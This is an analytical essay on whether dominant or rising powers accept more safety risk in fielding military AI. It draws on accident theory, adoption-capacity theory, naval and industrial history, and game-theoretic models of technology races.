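# Whether incumbent or challenger powers take more safety risk in adopting military AI

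## What counts as more safety risk

Military AI is machine-learning software used by armed forces. Such software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It ranges from tools that summarise documents or recognise vehicles in drone footage to weapons that select their own targets. The dominant power may rush to adopt it to protect its lead, and rivals may rush to close the gap. Rushing can mean fielding software that fails, kills the wrong people or draws a government into a fight it did not want. Scholars and officials disagree about whether the dominant power or its rivals accept more of that danger, and the disagreement is hard to settle because "more risk" can mean several things.

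### Incumbents, challengers, leaders and laggards

An incumbent is the state or military that holds the leading position before the new technology arrives. A challenger is a state trying to overtake the incumbent or offset its strengths. The terms technology leader and laggard describe only who is ahead or behind in the new technology, and the incumbent is often not the technology leader.

The United States is the incumbent at sea, although even there the answer depends on which ships one counts. China has 234 warships to the US Navy's 219, according to EurAsian Times' *China To Surpass U.S. Navy In Submarine Strength*, but it remains years behind in submarines and aircraft carriers. The United States has 11 carriers and China reportedly wants nine by 2035, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Navy faces growing shipbuilding and fleet expansion challenge*.

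The United States lags in small drones. Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's programme to build a domestic drone industry, told Reuters in *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (2026) that Ukraine will make between six and seven million small attack drones in 2026. He said his own $1.1 billion programme will have ordered just under 200,000 in total by February 2027. In the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), the Secretary of Defense complained that US units lacked the small lethal drones they needed while adversaries together built millions a year. In the same memo, which the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted, the Secretary conceded that adversaries had "a head start" in small drones but said American scientists led in AI.

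The United States is the incumbent in carriers, behind in cheap drones and, by its own account, the leader in AI. Ukraine makes more drones than the United States but is not its challenger. Leading in drones also doesn't mean leading in military AI, because a human pilot can fly a small attack drone through its camera with no machine learning on board.

### From an accident to an unwanted war

An accident is a failure that causes unintended harm, such as a crash or a missile hitting the wrong building. Inadvertent escalation is a conflict that starts or grows although no leader meant it to. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, divides such escalation into two kinds. It is accidental when operators make mistakes, such as bombing the wrong target or straying over a border, or when leaders fail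 to control their forces. It is inadvertent, in the study's narrower sense, when one side deliberately does something that it doesn't consider an escalation but the enemy does. The broader sense of inadvertent escalation covers both kinds, and a single incident can pass from one to the other.

In a hypothetical case, a patrol drone over a disputed strait misidentifies a rival's coastguard cutter as a missile boat and fires. This is an accident, because nobody ordered an attack on a cutter. The rival's admiral cannot inspect the drone's software, assumes the strike was deliberate, and sinks the ship that launched the drone, which seems a proportionate reply. The government that owned the drone has not yet found the fault, so it considers the sinking unprovoked and bombs the admiral's base, starting a war that neither government wanted.

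Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe how an insecure or badly trained AI system could cause escalation without any weapon misfiring, by giving decision-makers wrong information that they believe and act on.

Such chains seldom end in war. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, points out that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders held off from retaliating after Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane. *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation* reviews Lin-Greenberg's wargames and surveys, in which the loss of a drone tended to provoke a milder response than the loss of a crewed aircraft. This is somewhat reassuring when a drone is shot down, but less so when a drone kills people, as in the strait. In either case, a state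 can have many accidents with little escalation, or a single accident that escalates because of its timing.

### Willingness, skill and exposure

Someone who says that a state "takes more risk" with a weapon may be referring to the state's willingness, skill or exposure. Willingness is how much danger its leaders knowingly accept to get a more capable system or to get one sooner. Skill is how well its engineers, crews and testers prevent failure. Exposure is how many systems it uses, for how long, and in how dangerous a setting.

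"More safety risk" can mean a higher failure rate or more failures in total, and the two measures can rank the powers differently. Suppose an incumbent operates 1,000 AI-guided systems and 0.5% of them fail in a year, while a challenger operates 200 and 2% of them fail. The challenger has the higher failure rate, but the incumbent has more failures, with five to the challenger's four.

- Incumbent: 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 failures a year
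- Challenger: 200 × 0.02 = 4 failures a year

Each of the challenger's systems is four times as dangerous, but the incumbent has more accidents because its force is five times as large. The larger force will have more accidents whenever its advantage in numbers is greater than its advantage in reliability. If the challenger grew to 250 systems without getting better at running them, it would have as many accidents as the incumbent. At 1,000 systems, it would have 20 a year.

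Neither figure measures willingness to take risks. Perhaps the incumbent could have cut its failure rate to 0.1% with another year of testing but its commanders declined to wait, while 2% is the lowest rate the challenger's engineers can achieve. In that case the incumbent has safer systems but is more willing to take risks. A high failure rate can come from recklessness or inexperience, and an outsider who sees only the failures will struggle to tell which.

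The count also leaves out how bad each failure is, so it ranks five failures in scheduling software above one in a missile-warning system, even though the one is more serious. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) defines risk as the likelihood of an event combined with its consequences, and argues that comparing likelihoods makes sense only for similar hazards.

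Aircraft carriers are a real example of how a very low error rate can still produce several serious errors when a task is repeated often enough. A plane landing on a carrier catches a cable, and before each landing the crew must set the machinery behind the cables for that plane's weight. A wrong setting can tear off the plane's hook or let the plane roll into the sea. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) puts the rate of serious uncorrected errors at about one in a million. But a single ship may make between 600 and 1,000 settings on a busy flying day, and experienced personnel guessed that six or seven such errors had occurred across the US fleet in twenty years. A navy without carriers would have had no such errors, but it also wouldn't have learned to operate carriers.

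Skill can improve a great deal. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives US Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are raw counts, so some of the fall may reflect a change in how much the navy flew.

### Two accounts of why accidents happen

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His *Accidents, Normal* traces such disasters to interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways designers did not foresee, and tight coupling, where there is so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. At Three Mile Island, operators could have handled any one of the four faults that coincided, but together the faults produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. A university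 is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow classes military early-warning systems as both complex and tightly coupled. In such systems, what he calls "system accidents" are rare but inescapable, and extra safeguards may add to the complexity. His remedy is to redesign these systems, scale them back or give them up. He distinguishes system accidents from the far more common failures of single components, which are preventable and multiply when managers press for output.

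High-reliability theory began with organisations that should have failed constantly but did not. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied two US carriers at sea, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, where almost the whole crew turned over about every forty months. They credited the ships' record to culture and structure. Training never stopped, and almost everyone was teaching one job while learning another. As many as a dozen people might listen in for mistakes as crews set the landing machinery. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt flying on seeing a danger, and faced no penalty for being wrong. All this takes time at sea. When the navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to crew and equipment rose visibly. Rochlin and colleagues also expected the Soviet navy, then fitting out its first large carrier, to lose lives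 while it learned, unless it was remarkably lucky. This prediction was based on a lack of skill and would have held however cautious Soviet admirals were.

Perrow's account implies that the power with the most complex and tightly coupled systems should expect the most system accidents, because care can prevent only some of them. That power will often be the richer incumbent. The high-reliability researchers give more weight to long practice, which would put a newcomer in greater danger.

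The evidence has not settled whether normal accident theory or high-reliability theory is right. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, and Perrow reports that he found high-reliability theory inadequate. Leveson and colleagues think the same record could reflect either luck or effective defences. They also argue, against both theories, that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers coupled it loosely, keeping aircraft far apart and dividing the sky into separate sectors. Looser coupling often reduces efficiency, however, so part of what seems inevitable in Perrow's account is a decision about how much performance to give up. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) adds that both theories neglect how militaries acquire software, often from contractors who hear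 little from the people who will use it.

### Why a race might cut testing

The most common worry about military AI is that states will willingly skip safety checks because they believe they are in a race. Scharre makes this argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) while denying that an arms race exists. On one standard definition, an arms race requires military spending to grow by more than 10% a year, and AI research took up about 0.7% of the US defence budget in fiscal year 2020. But Scharre thinks the belief alone is enough to do damage. Machine-learning systems fail in unfamiliar ways, and the methods for testing them are immature, so proper testing is slow. A commander who expects a rival to field a system first will be less willing to wait for testing. Nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology until someone has tested it, so a military that cuts testing also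 knows less about how much danger it has accepted.

Militaries have reason to resist safety risk because they want weapons they can trust, and they often accept bulkier or heavier equipment if it is more robust. But they also tolerate more accidents than most civilian employers would. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force.

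Scharre's clearest example of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to land like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, and in April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was involved, so the case is weak evidence that rivalry reduces testing, though it is good evidence that haste does. Slow development doesn't prevent safety risks either, since the F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to first operational deployment and still went into production before its first test flight.

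States that are ahead can also feel they are racing. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy, which describes a race in which "speed wins".

### Three positions and a thin record

Whether a state can adopt military AI at all depends on its money and its organisation. Among states that can, there are three competing answers about who takes more risk:

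- Challengers do, because a state that is behind has more to gain by trading safety for speed, an idea that researchers have explored with mathematical models of races.
- Incumbents do, because they have more systems in use, more commitments to meet and a lead to lose.
- Insecurity matters more than rank, because a state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack will accept dangers that a safer state would refuse.

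These are difficult to test against events because militaries hide most of the necessary information. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, writes that classification keeps performance data from outside researchers and that the state secrets privilege can keep it out of court. Sullivan adds that even insiders often cannot establish what was at the place a weapon struck, and that officers have incentives to record a doubtful strike as a success. Israel's AI targeting tools helped its forces go from identifying about 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, but outsiders still cannot say how accurate those tools are.

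Accident investigations also have gaps. Perrow observes that investigators tend to blame operators, and that nobody examines the plants where the same faults were present but no accident happened. On the carriers, crews did not document a wrong setting if someone corrected it in time. The record is probably also more complete for some countries than for others. The V-22's missing tests are public knowledge because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, investigated the programme. A state with no such auditor could cut just as many tests without any public record, so a longer list of known American failures is poor evidence that Americans are more careless.

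## What money and organisation let a military adopt

A military can take risks only with systems it has adopted, and many militaries fail to adopt innovations they want. The best-known explanation is political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it.

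The theory is about new ways of fighting, which can lag well behind the hardware. A navy that buys an aircraft carrier has not adopted carrier warfare until its crews can launch and recover aircraft in large numbers and coordinate them with the rest of the fleet.

### Financial intensity and organisational capital

Financial intensity is how much each unit of an innovation costs and how far civilian uses can share that cost. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, contrasts railways with stealth technology. Shipping goods by rail was profitable in the nineteenth century, so dense rail networks spread around the world and no army kept an advantage in rail transport for long. Stealth has no civilian market, is expensive and is hard to engineer, so few states have copied it.

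Organisational capital is a military's ability to change its structure, training and priorities to use an innovation. It is harder to measure than money. According to Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz uses three indicators:

- Critical task focus is how broadly a military defines its main job, which Horowitz judges from internal documents. The US Marines define theirs broadly, which should make a new way of fighting easier to accept.
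- Experimentation is how much a military spends on trying out disruptive ideas, which Horowitz takes from budget data.
- Organisational age is the time since the last change of regime or the last major war that the state lost. Older organisations tend to have more layers of approval and more people who can block a change.

The age indicator counts against incumbents almost by definition. A state usually holds the leading position because it has not lost a major war recently, so its military will count as old. The method is also somewhat circular, because Horowitz infers how much organisational capital an innovation requires from how much the first adopter had. If a flexible military happens to adopt an innovation first, the innovation will appear to require a lot of organisational capital, even if a rigid military could have adopted it.

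### The four combinations

Innovations differ in how much money and organisational change they require. Lin-Greenberg, in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives historical examples of each combination of high or low financial cost and high or low organisational change. States that don't adopt an innovation can look for a counter, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral.

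| Money needed | Organisational change needed | Speed of spread | Likely adopters | Likely response of the rest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Most states that want it | Few need an alternative | Chemical warfare |
| High | Low | Medium | Rich states, mostly existing powers | Ally with an adopter | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Flexible organisations, rich or poor | Keep to old methods or seek a counter | Blitzkrieg, suicide bombing |
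| High | High | Slow | Very few | Seek a counter, ally or stop competing | Carrier warfare |

When an innovation is costly but easy to absorb, incumbent powers can buy it first and the ranking of states changes little. An innovation that is cheap but disrupts how a military is organised threatens incumbents more. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but only the German army had worked out how to combine them in the fast offensive now known as blitzkrieg, which it used to defeat France that year.

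The theory also predicts that the first adopter gains more the longer its monopoly lasts. Late adopters should face lower barriers because others have already done the expensive learning, so they can gain ground quickly once they start.

### The aircraft carrier

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch planes to spot targets for battleship guns. The United States and Japan were rising naval powers with less invested in battleships. In Horowitz's account, this freed them to see the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own.

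Money alone cannot explain the difference between the three navies, since all of them faced spending cuts and arms treaties after 1919 (Hone and Mandeles 1987, *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*). Benbow's *British Naval Aviation in World War II* attributes Britain's lost lead partly to tight budgets, but also to the navy's loss of its air arm to the new Royal Air Force, which gave naval flying a very low priority. According to The Naval Review's *The Dawn of Carrier Strike*, the air force did not supply the carriers with the latest combat planes because it assumed that naval aircraft would seldom fight other aircraft. Organisation also affected careers. An American law of 1925 required carrier captains to be aviators, so an ambitious officer could rise by flying. A British officer who wanted to fly joined the air force, where promotion favoured officers who believed in strategic bombing.

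However, this version makes the Americans look better than they were. *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) includes a study of the three navies which finds that all of them underestimated air power at sea, the British most and the Japanese least. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, writes that the US Navy also planned around battleships until 1941. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* made a surprise strike on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 the *Lexington* carried out a simulated air attack on Pearl Harbor. The navy's evaluators wrote cautiously about both and focused on operational shortcomings. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King warned against using carriers for sustained strikes.

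Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor crippled the American battleships and left carriers as the main offensive weapon by default. The navy then had to learn carrier warfare in battle. Around Guadalcanal in late 1942, its carriers fought singly or in loose pairs, with improvised communications and unreliable control of their fighters. The navy lost the *Wasp* and the *Hornet*, and the *Enterprise* suffered heavy damage. By 1944 carriers sailed in close groups with a shared radar picture, and every fighter carried a transponder that identified it as friendly, which made crews less likely to shoot down their own planes.

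Japan had begun the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots, but it trained replacements too slowly to recover from its losses. The Japanese navy was therefore the most perceptive of the three in peacetime but learned less well than the American navy in war, a change that a single score for organisational capital would not capture. The Royal Navy did not stay rigid either. Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, in *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, credit it with developing the angled flight deck, steam catapult and optical landing aid before the US Navy did. These made it practical to fly high-performance jets from ships.

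Most other states never tried to adopt carrier warfare. They greatly preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to a finding quoted in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Horowitz's book. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. China's navy had been working on it for two decades by 2018 and, in Horowitz's judgment, was only starting to become competent.

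### Battleships, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing

The other cases in the book give the theory mixed support. Battlefleets fit it well. Britain's *Dreadnought* and the big-gun battleships that followed were so much better than earlier ships that old fleets lost much of their value. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, this eventually helped Germany gain on Britain, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

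Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, and even a crude bomb gives a state enormous power. The expense kept the number of nuclear states small, and many states that could have built a bomb chose an alliance with the United States instead. As knowledge spread and costs fell, poorer states could work towards a bomb gradually.

Suicide bombing is cheap but demands a lot of an organisation, which must recruit people willing to die and must accept losing their expertise. Horowitz found that older, established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did.

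Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed that case and argue instead, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), that groups adopt suicide bombing when they face technologically superior enemies. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), they object to how Horowitz measured age across 233 terrorist groups. He counted the years from each group's founding to 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year had an age of 23. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some may have formed to use it. When the Gillis added a measure of how heavily armoured the enemy's army was, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

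The Gillis' measure, a count of armoured vehicles, is also imperfect because, as Horowitz replied, suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations. But their broader complaint is hard to dismiss. Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. The same confusion could arise with military AI, because a state that holds back may lack the skill or may have decided that the system is too dangerous.

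### Two forecasts for AI

Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a weapon, and that no military use of it yet counted as a major innovation. The theory therefore has to be applied to each use separately. Software that labels drone footage, as in the Pentagon's Project Maven, doesn't change an air force's structure or its high-status jobs, but swarms of cheap drones that made fighter jets obsolete would threaten the pilots who run it. Costs also vary. Training an advanced model takes expensive computing hardware, but a finished model needs far less computing power to run and is easier to spread because it is software.

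He set out two scenarios without choosing between them. In the first, civilian firms drive progress and military uses stay close to commercial ones. AI then spreads quickly, a lead is hard to keep, and the gap between the United States and other militaries narrows. Since their systems are of roughly similar quality, the militaries that field more of them or organise better around them gain the advantage.

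In the second scenario, the most important military uses of AI have no civilian counterpart, such as an algorithm that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition might need so much protection from hacking and deception that militaries could not use a commercial version. AI then spreads slowly, and the first adopter gains a lasting advantage. Competition stays among powers such as the United States, China and Russia, and the leader is most at risk of falling behind through complacency.

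States face pressure to hurry whether military AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, they fear that a rival will gain an advantage they cannot copy, and if it spreads quickly, they feel they must race just to keep up. Software progress is also much harder to observe than an aircraft carrier under construction, so governments may assume the worst about their rivals.

By early 2025, parts of both forecasts had come true. The clearest case of fast spread was in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between a small attack drone and its pilot. AI guidance can recognise the target and steer the drone for the last few hundred metres, or in some cases two kilometres, without that link. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that elite pilots hit their targets up to 70–75% of the time and average pilots perhaps 15–20%. He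 put the rate with AI guidance above 80%, after about half an hour's training. That figure is based on what he had seen from the organisations building these systems, so it may be too high, but even a much lower rate would be a large gain for an average pilot.

In the same interview, Horowitz said that almost everyone could now afford precise weapons in large numbers. Schneider added that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown a follower could be three months behind in AI models, compared with three years for the hydrogen bomb.

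More complex systems were spreading less easily. American commands had been helping Ukraine to combine satellite images, radar and Russian phone records into a single picture for commanders, which takes much more than a good model. Joshi also said that Britain's Royal Air Force did not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. Horowitz thought militaries were underestimating how fast AI would improve, but he worried that American firms would lead in AI while bureaucracy and budgeting rules held back the government's use of it.

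In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leans towards the first scenario because he expects AI's many civilian uses to limit first-mover advantages in most areas. The question is still open for more advanced AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AI with general, human-like abilities would mainly give more actors destructive power or would change the nuclear balance.

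### The advantage of a broad industrial base

Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023), dispute the idea that civilian technology makes militaries more equal. They study general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, keep improving and depend on changes in other technologies to be fully useful. A military gains from a technology like electricity through hundreds of applications, which require a civilian economy with many people and firms that understand the technology.

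Their evidence comes from Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia's military sponsored electrical research and was good at some narrow applications. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and it pioneered radio jamming in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign suppliers, so when war cut off imports, its factories could not replace them. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans read Russian marching orders sent without proper encryption and captured 100,000 men. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, had effective wireless communications and signals intelligence.

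Russia's general poverty or a conservative officer corps might explain the same gap, so Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, which had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer, and in the Baltic its *Bars*-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 in total. Since Russia could handle a demanding new weapon, its failure with electricity probably had more to do with its industry. But the comparison covers only two countries, and the two technologies were not fully separate, because Russian submarines also suffered from dependence on German diesel-electric engines.

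The disagreement with Horowitz is partly about what counts as adoption. A challenger may quickly obtain one excellent guidance system, as Russia obtained good mines. But a state with a broader base gains more in logistics, intelligence and manufacturing over the following decades. Ding and Dafoe estimated that AI's full military effects might not arrive until the 2050s if it followed electricity's timetable, though they noted evidence that such delays have been getting shorter.

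A strong civilian industry helps a military only if the military can draw on it. Ding and Dafoe note that the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month before the First World War, when civilians with similar skills could make about $100. The army also preferred direct current for its coastal forts while industry moved to alternating current, and changed its policy only as the cost of a separate system rose. If the incumbent's military has better links to its AI industry than the challenger's does, AI could strengthen the existing order.

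### From adoption to safety

Adoption-capacity theory predicts who adopts an innovation and who gains power from it, but not how carefully they adopt it. The US Navy counts as a great success in carrier warfare despite the ships and crews it lost while learning. Horowitz comes closest to addressing safety when he assumes that operators will use AI only if it is at least as "effective or reliable" as the alternatives. But a commander in a hurry may accept a system that is more effective and less reliable. The theory can still help predict accidents, because it identifies militaries that can obtain a system before they know how to run it.

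One prediction is that more challengers will go through a dangerous period in which they have a military AI system but are not yet competent with it. Suppose a military needs five years to train testers, rewrite its procedures and teach its officers when to distrust a machine. If the new weapon is a ship that takes five years to build, the military can prepare while it waits. If the weapon is software that it can copy in a month, it may use the software for almost five years before it is ready. The high price of carriers kept most inexperienced navies from operating them at all, but software is cheap enough for more states to adopt.

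Half an hour of training may be enough to launch one of Ukraine's guided drones, but it is unlikely to teach an operator how the software fails. Joshi pointed out that on some stretches of the front anything that moves is probably a Russian military vehicle, but said he was much less sure that autonomy would suffice in crowded cities. A military that copied the software for use in a city would lack the conditions that made mistakes rare on those parts of the front.

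This prediction is about skill, so it applies to some challengers more than others. By Horowitz's indicators, a challenger with a young, experimental military may learn faster than the incumbent. The most accident-prone adopter would be a state that can afford the system but has a rigid military organisation, and it could be either an incumbent or a challenger.

Incumbents, according to the theory, face a different danger, which is having to adopt in a hurry. An old organisation resists change until a defeat or a rival's success discredits its habits, and then it must adopt quickly and at scale, as the US Navy did in 1942. Delay can also make adoption safer, since a late adopter can study other states' accidents and start with more mature technology. The risk depends largely on what the incumbent does while it waits. The US Navy had trained pilots and run exercises between the wars, so in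 1942 it mainly lacked doctrine and coordination. An incumbent that had ignored the technology would have to learn everything at once, and in its haste it might also choose an innovation that leaves it weaker, which is known as harmful innovation.

Ding and Dafoe's argument suggests that a state with a broad AI industry should have more engineers who can test and repair its systems, and so a lower failure rate. But it should also find many more uses for AI, and could still have the most accidents in total because of that added exposure. If its military pays too little to attract those engineers, it could have the exposure without the lower failure rate.

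These predictions imply different patterns over time. If challengers fail mainly because they are inexperienced, their failure rates should start high and fall as their training improves. A challenger whose failure rate stayed high for years, even though it had the people and money to improve, would seem more likely to have chosen to accept the danger. If incumbents fail because they delay and then rush, their failures should increase after a shock such as a lost battle or a rival's sudden success, most steeply where they had done the least testing beforehand.

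## The case that challengers take more risk

Adoption-capacity theory suggests that inexperienced challengers will have more accidents without meaning to take more risk. A stronger claim is that challengers knowingly accept more danger, because whoever is losing has the most to gain from a risky move. In ice hockey, a team that is a goal down in the last minute often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, while the leading team keeps its goalkeeper. The switch makes the trailing team more likely to concede again, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

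A state that is behind in a military technology may reason in the same way. It will probably stay behind if it tests its systems as thoroughly as its rival does, so it may skip tests for a chance to catch up, even though its systems may then fail. The leader could also save time by skipping tests, but it expects to win anyway, so it would risk a good position for a small gain. The usual historical example is the Soviet Union's hurried nuclear submarines. Some analysts expect weaker nuclear powers to automate their forces more readily for similar reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the argument to AI that far exceeds human abilities, and warns that officials could "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than lag behind a rival.

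### A worked gamble

An example with invented numbers shows when the gamble makes sense. Suppose that a state gains 100 if it wins a race and loses E if its rival wins. E measures enmity, or how bad the state thinks its rival's victory would be. Taking fewer safety precautions raises the state's chance of winning, but it brings a 10% chance of a disaster in which the state loses 200 and nobody wins.

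Take a capable laggard that has a 10% chance of winning if it is careful and a 30% chance if it cuts corners and avoids disaster. Its average results are:

- Careful: 0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × E = 10 − 0.90E
- Cutting corners: 0.10 × (−200) + 0.90 × (0.30 × 100 − 0.70 × E) = 7 − 0.63E

If the laggard doesn't mind its rival winning (E = 0), being careful is better than gambling by 3 points. As E grows, the value of being careful falls faster than the value of gambling, because being careful lets the rival win more often. The two choices are equally good when E is about 11, and above that the laggard gambles. The same calculation gives very different thresholds for states in other positions.

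| State | Chance of winning if careful | Chance if it cuts corners and avoids disaster | Cuts corners when E is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable laggard | 10% | 30% | 11 |
| Distant laggard | 1% | 3% | 156 |
| Leader | 90% | 95% | 445 |

Cutting corners triples the chance of winning for both the capable laggard and the distant laggard. But the distant laggard gains only two percentage points for the same 10% risk of disaster, so it cuts corners only if it hates its rival intensely. The leader would cut corners only if it considered its rival's victory more than twice as bad as disaster, so with these numbers, a leader that regards disaster as the worst outcome would never do so.

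However, the leader may become less careful once the laggard cuts corners. If the capable laggard does so, the leader's chance of winning falls from 90% to 70%. If the leader can get back to 90% by cutting corners too, its threshold drops from 445 to about 43. When both states cut corners, their chances of winning are back where they started, but the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 19%.

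The leader's new threshold is still about four times the capable laggard's, although each gains 20 percentage points by cutting corners. The thresholds differ because a disaster would deprive the leader of a probable victory, while the laggard would probably have lost anyway.

### When a laggard deploys too early

In the worked example each state chooses once. Real states can also wait and learn more about a technology before they use it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, built a mathematical model of a race with that option. It works as follows:

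1. Two states each have a low, middle or full level of knowledge about a new technology. In every period each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, so a laggard may catch up by luck.
2. Both states see each other's level and then choose at the same time. A state can wait or deploy the most capable version it knows how to build. With more than the lowest level of knowledge, it can also deploy a less capable version that it understands better.
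3. A deployment may win the race, achieve nothing or cause a disaster that hurts both states. More capable versions are more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster unless the state has full knowledge.
4. If nobody has won and there has been no disaster, the race goes on to another period.

The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both states get −1 in a disaster. Here e is again enmity, which is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Waiting gives a state time to learn how to deploy safely, but its rival may deploy first.

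Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard cuts corners on safety when enmity is high and it is close enough to the leader to have a real chance of winning. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, it leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. When a laggard that would cut corners catches up, the shared danger falls, because a state that knows more can field an equally powerful system more safely. The leader may also deploy earlier, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

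The model implies that safety research can reduce total risk by less than expected, or even increase it. If states are holding back the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version somewhat safer may persuade them to use it.

Stafford and colleagues' result applies to a state that is behind in a technology, strongly opposed to the leader and close enough to catch up, so it supports a narrower claim than "challengers take more risk". An incumbent that has fallen behind in a technology has a reason to take safety risks that a challenger leading in it lacks. By this logic, the United States has more reason to take safety risks with small drones, where it is behind, than with aircraft carriers.

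### Close races and hidden capabilities

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask how the danger changes with what states know about each other. In their model each state starts with some capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s, so each unit of safety costs one unit of performance. This is a simple form of the safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between making a system more capable or sooner available and making it safer. State 1's chance of beating state 2 is

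e^(m × performance of state 1) / [e^(m × performance of state 1) + e^(m × performance of state 2)]

Here e is about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead in performance matters. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. The winner then deploys the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

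More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since giving up a little safety greatly improves the odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is low early in research and rises as the path to the technology becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The United States then spent heavily on the project, and in 1945 it conducted the first nuclear test although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

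If each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, weaker states choose less safety. This result is the clearest support for the challenger argument in any of these models. A state that knows it is weak expects to lose unless it gives up safety for performance, while a strong state expects to win even if it is careful.

When capabilities are public, in the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard's level is the leader's multiplied by one minus enmity. With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard chooses 0.25. The laggard takes more risk but still loses, because the leader has given up just enough safety to stay in front. The leader then deploys a system with a 50% chance of disaster. If the lead were 0.5 or more,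 the leader could choose full safety and still win.

Someone counting disasters in this race would blame the leader for all of them, even though the laggard was willing to take more risk and pressure from the laggard made the leader less careful. In practice both sides deploy military AI, so the loser's systems can cause harm too. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the loser's safety also affects the risk of disaster, and the race became more dangerous because each state's care protects both of them less, which gives each less reason to be careful.

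When capabilities are public, states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer overall, except in very decisive races.

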